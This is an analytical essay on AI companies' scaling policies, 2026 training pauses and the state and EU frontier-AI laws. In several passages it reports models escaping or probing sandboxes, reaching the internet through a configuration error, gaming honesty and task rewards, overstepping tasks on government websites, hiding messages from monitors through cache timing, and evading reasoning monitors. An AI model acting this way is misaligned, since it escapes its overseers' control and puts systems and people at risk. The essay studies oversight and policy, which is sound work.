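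Some pauses came before any known harm outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways once a limited group of staff began using it. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but this one often kept looking for a way out. OpenAI saw this when it gave the model a public benchmark for training small language models quickly. It suspended access and built new tests from the failures. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI also changed the model's training because the model retained instructions less reliably in long sessions.

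Anthropic had acted on internal warnings too. In February it discarded three days of RL training for Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and was gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month, a much smaller step than pausing training, because it was producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and removed those until staff had fixed them.

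To find out how much harm such problems could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own rewards. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment suggests that even a short stop can make later models safer if staff use it to repair the training. But Anthropic admits that its work in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, where Claude later reached real systems.

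### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a model reaching the top threshold in a company's policy. OpenAI's equivalent of an RSP is its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as capability that could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and Critical capability as capability that could open entirely new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a system that reaches High, and must also have them during development if the system reaches Critical. The first version of the framework also set separate thresholds for deployment and further training, a distinction that Mowshowitz welcomed in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

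Reaching Critical therefore does not oblige OpenAI to stop, unless the safeguards are missing. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws that the software's makers do not know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

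On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might be at this level. It began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, and held back Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. This stop came closest of any in 2026 to the conditional pause defenders had imagined, because an assessment of the model's ability led the company to stop some work until safeguards were ready, even though it was still unsure whether Astra had reached the level.

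But Astra already existed by then. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The requirement for safeguards during development can protect only the development that remains once the company notices what the model can do.

Further tests confirmed the suspicion. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI feared Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the user's computer once the browser opened a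 file. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, 27 days after first raising the possibility of that designation. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence. A limited set of organisations got access first, and Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's plan to give it to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. By the next week, Astra was available in several OpenAI products, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* advertised as running the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

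The quick release does not prove that OpenAI broke its rule, because a company that prepares safeguards early enough could release a model on the day it confirms the model is Critical. OpenAI stated that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, a judgement the framework left to the company. It did not use its escape clause or argue that rivals had forced the release.

Part of OpenAI's evidence concerned misuse. In its jailbreak tests, 8.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests got past Astra's own refusals, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if an attacker tried ten times, and each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 59 per cent. The real figure could be much lower, because attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches risky accounts more closely. Someone still has to decide how many successes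 are acceptable, because the phrase "sufficiently minimize" does not specify a number.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned work, by adding decoy targets to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model could also pass this safety evaluation by recognising the decoys.

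Researchers would normally look for signs of that in the model's written reasoning. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that Astra appears to write down less of its reasoning than earlier models did. In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though the evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the models to try. OpenAI still found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

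Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself during the same weeks. Anthropic had similarly narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the month the company had to meet it. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which wanted to extend its rules to cover more of training and still judged Astra by the existing threshold. But both companies were revising their rules just as those rules began to restrict them.

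### What stopping cost

The pauses counter the cruder version of the pessimists' objection, that no company will ever slow down for safety. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources to safety. OpenAI's new monitoring needs roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

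Anthropic had also given up income for safety work. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its earlier work. Neither company said how much income it lost.

OpenAI built a small conditional pause into its daily operations. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, which should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule favours stopping when in doubt, as pessimists want for AI development as a whole, but it applies only after a monitor has detected a likely violation.

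The delays were short compared with those that worried Karnofsky, who thought that Anthropic might need years to meet the next security standard. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated in January, it grows by about 8 per cent in two weeks. A complete two-week stop would have delayed that much progress, and OpenAI's stop was only partial, because it continued smaller-scale training while its largest run was on hold. Both companies also stopped over problems that they knew how to work on, such as weak isolation and missing monitors, so the stops are much weaker evidence of what a company would do if the missing safeguard were a way to align a superintelligence.

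Some OpenAI safety researchers thought development was still going much too fast. Jasmine Wang wrote that it was "hard to overstate how dangerous speeding towards RSI is", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. She was one of nearly 1,400 people who signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development. Her colleague Mikita Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10 per cent. Mowshowitz collected these statements in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, after OpenAI had dismissed Wang, Balesni and Tomek Korbak.

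The three believe that OpenAI fired them for their safety advocacy. OpenAI says they violated its rules on sensitive information and denies that their concerns played any part, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The outside evidence does not settle who is right. But a company that decides for itself whether to pause relies partly on employees willing to object, and the three feared that the dismissals had made their former colleagues less willing.

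### The September failure and the October restart

OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, after introducing new requirements for the training environment. Twenty-three days later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It was the company's second pause in three months. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports that, shortly before the pause became public, news emerged that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on American government websites and found developers' access keys on one of them.

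OpenAI had already tested its research environments during the summer pause. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. They could use these to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also communicated between isolated tasks by manipulating a processor's temporary memory and timing how long data took to load, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

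OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The company said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors (quoted in The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

The September incident is the best evidence that a company can resume too soon without being dishonest. OpenAI had written new requirements in August and believed it was ready to continue, but it learned that its containment was inadequate when a model got through it. A defender can point out that OpenAI caught the incident, stopped again and repaired more than the original fault.

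Outsiders have had only a partial view of the repairs. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal safety systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, and in October they reported several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. METR also said that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access to its systems similar to an employee's, though not to the designs of its models. OpenAI promised to bring in outside assessors too, but none of these arrangements lets an outsider order a pause.

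OpenAI resumed training under one lasting restriction, which it announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its frontier models now train without live internet access and use a stored collection of web pages instead. OpenAI intends to keep this rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget noted that it did not explain what those safeguards would be. In 2023 Hubinger had criticised pause campaigners for being similarly vague about their condition for resuming.

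GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger example for defenders because test results led OpenAI to hold it back before release. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. However, OpenAI halted only the release. It had called the previous version its most aligned model to date only weeks earlier, so good results for one model may be weak evidence about the next.

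### Safety cases before training continues

By November OpenAI was proposing to require a safety case before a large training run could continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's proposal would extend their use from deploying a system to training one.

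The proposal moves towards the pessimists' position, because a developer that cannot make its case would have to stop. Barnett and Thiergart suggested a similar rule in 2024, which would require developers to justify the assumptions behind their tests. In August a safety case for OpenAI's largest run would have had to argue that models could not escape from the training environment. That argument would probably have been wrong, but outside experts who read it could have tried to disprove it before the run restarted. Most of that benefit disappears if OpenAI both writes and approves its safety cases.

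A safety case for training is also harder to make than one for a finished product, because the model changes during training. Evidence from early in a run may no longer apply by the end, so the developer would need to keep testing the model and updating the safety case.

For now, such a safety case would have to rely heavily on containment. OpenAI cut off internet access partly because of the current state of alignment research, which suggests that it does not yet trust alignment alone to keep a model within its limits. The safety case would therefore resemble the Redwood researcher's control argument. But containment depends on software, and Astra reached the Critical threshold because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. Each improvement in that ability makes the safety case harder to defend for the next model.

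## Whether scaling policies give cover to the race

Even if the tests were accurate and companies always stopped when their own rules required it, scaling policies could still do harm by making governments and the public less willing to demand a halt. Critics have suggested four ways this might happen: the name makes further scaling sound responsible, officials mistake weak policies for strong ones, companies use the policies to make a halt look extreme, and people and money go into testing instead of campaigns for limits.

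In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano argued that even Anthropic's early policy made a pause more likely, because the company might not get the required protections ready in time.

### The name and the middle ground

Joe Collman wanted to drop the word "scaling" from the name, because whether to scale was the question. He compared the phrase to "responsible fishing", which assumes that people will keep fishing, with some restrictions. His replacement, "responsible training and deployment policy", has much the same weakness, since it assumes that training can be responsible. Campos, writing as simeon_c, thought the framing implied that a long stop was not an option. He suggested that "catastrophic scaling" would be more accurate if nobody could rule out a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

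Critics also objected to defenders presenting scaling policies as a compromise. ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies* originally called them "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes, and offered them as a possible middle ground between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. A commenter on Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) replied that a middle ground is not always sensible, since someone whose life is in danger does not negotiate with the attacker over how many limbs to lose. Karnofsky answered that being a compromise counts in a policy's favour because it can unite more people, but does not settle the matter.

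METR removed both phrases when it edited the text in October 2023. The new version says scaling policies are meant to appeal to both groups. METR evidently thought the original wording could mislead people, but the edit doesn't show that anyone was misled.

The critics' evidence about the name is mostly their own sense of what the words imply. Researchers could test this part of the objection by showing officials the same policy under different names and asking whether they would support a halt. If the name made no difference to their answers, this part of the objection would fail. There is already some reason to think the name matters little, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose names without "responsible" or "scaling" and still kept building larger models. Whatever a company calls its rules, they include the assumption that development continues until a test stops it.

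### Strong policies and weak ones

Akash Wasil, whom Hubinger accused of laziness in 2023, worried that the debate had turned into a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone makes an ambitious claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the ambitious one. He feared that officials would hear a description of an excellent scaling policy and think too highly of the policies that existed.

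He thought a company with an excellent policy would name its tests, the scores at which it would stop, and the safeguards it would then use, and explain why it expected them to work. In his made-up example, a company stops scaling if a model scores above 20 on one test for deception, and resumes only when the model scores below 10 on a more conservative test. The company would also need a way to deal with rivals that published a vague policy or none. In the real policies, he found loose promises about security, no settled plan for ASL-4, and permission to break the commitments if a less careful rival was about to win.

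Wasil attributed some of the gaps to the state of the science rather than bad faith, and he thought Anthropic was right to admit that it might have to break its policy in an emergency. Another commenter argued that nobody could write a much better policy because nobody knew what the right tests were. Wasil replied that, in that case, the policies' defenders should tell governments that no adequate policy was possible yet, that the world might need to pause for decades, and that officials should start preparing emergency powers and ways to monitor hardware. He would have been more sympathetic if METR and Anthropic had said that they would welcome a moratorium or a licensing system and thought scaling policies might be useful in the meantime.

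Hubinger said that he agreed with this. But the same exchange shows how easily a claim about scaling policies can shift. Hubinger first called good policies "an effective way to implement a pause", and then the most effective way he knew of. A reader pointed out that these claims differ, because the best method anyone knows of may still not work. Hubinger thought both were consistent with his title, *RSPs are pauses done right*. If specialists could not agree on what the title claimed, a busy official could easily take it to mean more than Hubinger intended.

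Campos thought that having both METR's general template and each company's own policy encouraged the confusion. When someone criticised a company's policy as weak, defenders could reply that it was only the first version, or that nobody should expect too much of a voluntary measure. Defenders could also answer criticism of the whole idea by pointing to how strict a policy might be.

Company leaders sometimes described the rules as firmer than they were. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that under its policy Anthropic would "have to take increasingly strict" measures as its models became riskier. A listener might reasonably have thought that someone could force the company to do so, but Anthropic could rewrite the requirements itself.

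Policymakers were discussing responsible scaling early on, although METR's edited page says the policies were a first step for companies and not designed for policymakers. METR's page cites a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary. Still, officials can use a term without being misled by it. Wasil feared the misunderstanding might happen, but did not name an official who had made it. It would be good evidence for his view if a minister cited company policies as a reason not to legislate, and evidence against it if officials cited them as a reason to demand more.

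Some defenders did speak as plainly as Wasil wanted. Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that he did not want to be "even a small obstacle" if support for stronger action turned out to be greater than it seemed. Wasil said the post was loud and clear about the need for strict regulation, and that he would have been less critical of METR and Anthropic if they had said the same.

### Making a halt look extreme

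On 6 October 2023, less than three weeks after Anthropic's policy took effect, Amodei discussed it on the *Logan Bartlett Podcast*. He placed it between the extremes of building and releasing AI as fast as possible and stopping, either indefinitely or for a fixed period. He had some sympathy with the fear of those who wanted to stop, but said "that extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either".

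This is the clearest example of what the critics describe, because the company's head used its policy to present a pause as one of two unreasonable options. As one commenter pointed out, it doesn't show that METR held the same view. Wasil had made a similar mistake when he wrote that METR called supporters of a moratorium "extreme". He admitted that the word was his own and changed the sentence to say that METR implied these supporters were unrealistic.

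Amodei also presented the policy to governments at the British summit on 1 November (Amodei 2023, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). He described scaling policies as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. Together, the two talks showed that Anthropic wanted regulation but did not want it to begin with a halt.

It is harder to show that the policy caused Amodei to oppose a pause, or made his opposition more persuasive. A reader commenting on *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* recalled that in March 2023, six months before the policy, Anthropic had written that halting AI progress might be necessary. In a later interview, Amodei said that he did not advocate a pause and that one was not possible. His position seems to have hardened, which fits the critics' account. But a company without a scaling policy could argue just as well that a pause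 is impossible.

The policy may have had more influence on people who were already worried about AI. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many of them saw scaling policies as a compromise that let a company go ahead for now because it had promised to stop later. Habryka says this gave Anthropic's senior staff "social license", because people stopped criticising them for working there. Anthropic had this benefit for more than two years before it withdrew the promise.

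Habryka's evidence comes from his own conversations, though Drake Thomas's admission that the commitments helped Anthropic recruit supports part of his claim. Some of the staff who made these assurances probably believed them. In 2023 Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance that the security requirements would force Anthropic to pause, and he suggested that someone set up a prediction market on it. Habryka did, and by April 2026 the market's probability was about zero. Nobody has asked enough of the people who joined Anthropic or stopped criticising it whether they would have done so without the policy. If most of them would have, the social license it provided made little difference.

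### Where the people and the money went

In 2026 Habryka argued more broadly that people worried about AI had wasted huge resources on getting companies and governments to promise to slow down if particular dangers appeared. About three years earlier, he said, they could instead have told governments that progress was already too fast and should slow down at once. He thought most of the effort went into the promises, through testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research and through people who drafted commitments inside companies and governments.

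When another commenter said he was exaggerating, Habryka estimated that about 60 per cent of the field's talent and funding had moved to such plans. This was his impression, and he published no count of people or grants. The commenter pointed out that many researchers had worked on reducing or understanding misalignment instead, and said that METR and Apollo had moved away from the strategy at least a year earlier.

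Beth Barnes, who founded METR, replied that it had not taken many experienced people away from other work. She thought only two or three of its staff had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety. Another commenter, who recognised about half the names on the staff list, listed fourteen people who had been involved in the field for years. Barnes answered that several of them had come straight from university or from jobs such as grant-making, and apologised if her claim had been misleading. The commenter still thought the claim was overstated. For comparison, Barnes listed thirty people at Anthropic with several years of technical safety experience.

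Habryka agreed that METR had absorbed fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI. But he thought technical researchers were among the less valuable people to lose, and that the field had a greater shortage of organisers and communicators. If he was right, Barnes's count misses most of the loss that concerned Habryka. That loss would also be harder to measure, because a person who could have become a good campaigner may have no record of campaigning.

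Karnofsky disputed the history as well as the numbers, saying that people were already excited about evaluations before anyone proposed conditional commitments. He added that evaluations had other benefits and that most people in AI safety worked on neither evaluations nor conditional commitments. Habryka then argued that almost half of the field's safety talent worked at Anthropic, where most safety work in 2024 and 2025 had centred on the scaling policy. Karnofsky said this did not sound "remotely right". Habryka conceded that he had overstated the proportion and lowered his estimate to about 15 to 20 per cent of the work at Anthropic.

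That correction makes the 60 per cent figure hard to defend. If half of the field's people work at Anthropic and a fifth of their work serves the policy, that work makes up only 10 per cent of the field's effort. To reach 60 per cent, everyone outside Anthropic would have had to work on conditional commitments too. Habryka was counting money as well as people, so the two figures do not strictly contradict each other, but the share was probably well below 60 per cent.

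Even an accurate count would not show what these people would otherwise have done. Some might have campaigned for limits on AI, and others might have joined an AI company's product team. Their work on testing could also help a later campaign for a halt. Barnes said that METR tries to establish how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and that if governments become much more willing to act, METR could help them respond well. One participant conceded that Habryka's view of scaling policies had held up better than their own but rejected significant parts of his argument.

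A campaigner in the same discussion thought the money spent on evaluations should have gone to lobbying and raising public awareness. The campaigner suggested that donors could compare such projects by how many people each reached and by surveys of how many changed their minds. Good results would strengthen Habryka's case by showing that the neglected work could have achieved something.

### What defenders say in reply

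Hubinger did not ask anyone to choose between scaling policies and campaigns for a pause. He told Wasil that he was happy to see people make strong demands and wanted to help them make more concrete ones. This answers the charge that he opposed a halt, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that the policies drew attention away from one, because that could happen even if every defender of the policies also welcomed the campaigns.

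A second reply is that a public commitment makes it harder for a company to race without safeguards. When Anthropic withdrew its promise, almost all mainstream coverage described the company as abandoning or weakening its core safety commitments, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company that had promised nothing would not have drawn such headlines. Some American state laws now require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, although developers can still revise those frameworks.

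Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic should face consequences for breaking its promise. But he also expected the withdrawal to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety and to encourage people who wanted to go ahead regardless. If even Anthropic says it cannot stop alone, less careful companies can use that as an excuse. A broken promise may therefore give the race more cover than no promise would have, and defenders of the policy have to weigh this against whatever it achieved while it lasted.

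Karnofsky credits Anthropic's scaling policy with protections against misuse that the company would not otherwise have built. Their value to a pessimist depends on how likely a halt would have been without them.

Defenders also argue that the race would have continued without scaling policies. One piece of evidence comes from critics of company self-regulation, who pointed out that Meta had no scaling policy at the time and did not seem to suffer politically or commercially. The critics used this to argue that public pressure could not make companies keep their policies. But if a company could build leading models without a policy and meet no resistance, it did not need one as cover.

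### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what would have happened if companies had never written scaling policies. To show that the policies did more harm than good, a critic needs to estimate how likely a halt would have been without them, how much they reduced that chance, and how much safety they added in the meantime.

Whether scaling policies raise or lower the overall risk can depend on how likely a halt would have been without them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent if companies race without policies, 27 per cent if they race with them, and 10 per cent under a halt. If a halt would have had a 10 per cent chance without the policies, the overall risk without them is 28 per cent. Policies that removed any chance of a halt would still lower the risk slightly, to 27 per cent. If a halt would have had a 50 per cent chance, the overall risk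 without the policies is 20 per cent. Policies that reduced that chance to 40 per cent would then raise the risk slightly, to 20.2 per cent.

The leading critics and defenders disagree less than one might expect about the chance of an early halt. Habryka wrote that a sudden pause in 2023 had never seemed feasible to him. He thinks that, because of the policies, the world lost three years in which more people could have explained the danger to politicians and argued for legal liability, taxes on AI chips or limits on new data centres. He hoped such measures would gradually slow AI development until it had effectively stopped.

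Karnofsky thinks little was lost by not pausing in 2023. He once favoured an immediate pause, but by 2026 he thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at about the point where Anthropic's first policy implied the company should stop. The earlier pause would have denied researchers much of what they learned from newer models and, in his view, would hardly have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Pessimists could answer that the later pause did not happen either. Habryka wanted an early pause mainly because he thought it would have made further pauses much more likely.

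### What companies did about SB 1047

Companies' lobbying on particular bills is better evidence than opinions about what might have happened. A company that uses its scaling policy as cover should oppose binding rules and cite the policy as a reason governments do not need them, while one that means its policy as a model for law should support bills that would bind it.

The best-known test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans and made them liable for catastrophic harm. Habryka considers it the closest anyone came to the kind of direct regulation he wanted. Defenders of scaling policies could also cite the bill in their favor, because the safety plans it required resembled those policies.

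Anthropic did not fit either description neatly. In July 2024 it told legislators it would support the bill if they amended it. It wanted companies to design their own safety plans and the state to hold them responsible mainly after a catastrophe, instead of enforcing standards beforehand. These changes would have left more decisions with the companies, which is close to what the critics feared. Legislators made many of the changes. In August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

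OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks, while Meta had not yet published one. Having a framework therefore did not reliably lead a company to support regulation. With only four companies, each with different commercial interests, it is impossible to separate the effect of the policies from other influences. Anthropic gave the bill lukewarm support, and one commenter in 2026 found its statements too cagey for a company that was really worried about leaving AI safety to the companies.

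Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said that it singled out models by size and cost, without regard to whether people were using them in high-risk settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He did not say that company policies had made the bill unnecessary. This counts against the idea that scaling policies gave the companies decisive cover, though a governor's public reasons may not be his only ones. Opponents' private letters and meeting notes would be more revealing, particularly if they show lobbyists citing a company's own safety policy as a reason to reject the bill.

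## Whether a conditional pause is the only kind politics allows

A year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. New York and Illinois have since passed their own versions, and none of the three laws orders a developer to stop. This casts some doubt on the main political argument from defenders of conditional pauses, that governments and companies would accept a pause tied to evidence even though they would reject an immediate halt. Even if a halt is out of reach, a conditional pause may be too, and the answer may differ for a company acting alone, a legislature, and a group of countries making a treaty.

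Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause before keeping it had required much sacrifice. Later in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work for days or weeks after their models got out of test environments. Companies acting alone therefore seem willing to accept short stops that they control, to fix problems they know how to fix. No leading company has accepted a long pause on its own, whether conditional or immediate.

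### Laws built on safety frameworks

Legislatures have gone further than companies in some respects. Four sets of rules now build on the kind of safety framework that Anthropic introduced in 2023.

| Rules | Must a developer have a framework? | Must it follow the framework? | Must it stop? | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it signs the Code | Yes | Yes, if it judges the risk unacceptable | Since August 2025, with enforcement of the underlying law since August 2026 |
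| California's SB 53 | Yes, and publish it | Yes | No | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, and publish it | Yes | No | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, and publish it | Yes, with a yearly outside audit | No | From January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

The European wording is the strictest. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Under Measure 4.2, companies that sign "will only proceed" with developing, marketing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it must reduce them before proceeding. It has to withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary,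 add safeguards, and then reassess the risks.

On paper this is a conditional pause. It covers development as well as release, it puts the burden of proof on the developer, and Measure 4.2 makes no exception for companies with careless rivals. Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin to allow for tests that miss part of a model's ability, improvements after the test, and safeguards that people get around. These provisions address some of the main weaknesses that critics had found in the companies' own policies.

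But each company still writes its own standard. It defines risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what models can do, and explains why using them keeps the risk acceptable. Measure 4.1 gives no figure for acceptable risk, so Campos's complaint about missing limits still applies.

The timing of the checks is also weak. A company must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, but during training it can mostly rely on lighter tests at points it chooses. It then sends its reasons for proceeding to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. If a company should have stopped a training run halfway through, officials might not find out until the run was over.

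Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Act's duties bind every provider of such models in the EU, whether or not it signs. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models and have them recalled. A recall takes a model off the market but does not stop the company from training the next one.

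Much depends on whether the AI Office is willing and able to tell a company that its standard is too loose. The independent experts who led the drafting wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned the European Commission that nobody in the office had the job of following frontier AI developments.

California's law is easier to enforce because it requires less. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which SB 53 created, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds and safeguards, and how the developer reviews them when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It does not have to name a point at which the developer would stop.

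If a company promises to pause in this framework, state law holds it to the promise, but only until the company changes the text, which it can do without anyone's approval. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public may not learn that it has dropped the promise until after the fact.

A legal duty to keep promises may even discourage companies from making firm ones, because only a company that has promised to pause risks a penalty for carrying on. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law was probably not the main reason, since Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change seven months before Newsom signed the bill.

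The law does give the state information it lacked before. Developers must send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. But California (2025) defines these incidents narrowly. Three of the four categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach would have counted only under the fourth, if at all.

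In the United States, New York came closest to requiring a stop. The original RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, omits that ban and the original requirement for a yearly audit. Large developers still have to publish frameworks and follow them, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) explains. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the requirements could become stricter without a new law.

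The deleted ban is important evidence because it was a conditional limit. It would not have restricted training and would have applied only to models that posed an unreasonable risk. Defenders of such limits had expected them to meet much less opposition than a halt, but this one was still deleted.

Illinois brought back the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes it as the first American state AI law to require independent auditors. The auditors check whether a developer complies with its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The audit rule applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the penalties are small for companies of that size. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later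 ones, so even the higher penalty is less than 0.6 per cent of such a developer's yearly revenue.

The framework and audit duties in Illinois do not begin until January 2028, almost 18 months after Pritzker signed the law. If the length of the tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 131 days, it would grow about eighteenfold in that time.

These state laws may matter well beyond the three states. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that their similar rules amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. There is no federal equivalent, and WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) quotes the complaint that Congress and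 the president have "so far been unwilling" to pass one.

None of the four sets of rules limits the size of a training run, and no other government appears to have set a limit. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's law starts at 10<sup>26</sup>, but these thresholds only determine which developers have extra duties. MIRI's proposed agreement would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of California's threshold.

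### Two readings of weak political will

Karnofsky and Habryka argued about this record in 2026, after Anthropic had changed its policy. Karnofsky accepted that political will to slow AI for safety had fallen well short of his hopes, and that some of the original aims of scaling policies now looked untenable. But he thought the same evidence counted even more against the campaign for an immediate pause, because he had seen almost no support for limiting the size of training runs, only for requiring companies to report large ones.

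Habryka replied that hardly anyone had tried to pass direct limits. He meant measures such as liability, chip taxes and data centre moratoriums, not a sudden worldwide pause. Liability would work like a tax on AI development, and he expected it to burden more capable future systems most. He judged each measure by how much it would slow progress now and how well it would prepare governments to slow progress further.

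Habryka saw some movement towards such limits. SB 1047 contained liability rules, and Senator Bernie Sanders and other members of Congress had called for data centre moratoriums. He admitted that many of these proposals came from environmental worries he thought were confused, but he believed a more general fear of AI lay behind most of them.

By contrast, he thought conditional rules had made no progress in Congress, in the states or even in company policy. He had not heard a plausible proposal for connecting a capability test to a government's decisions.

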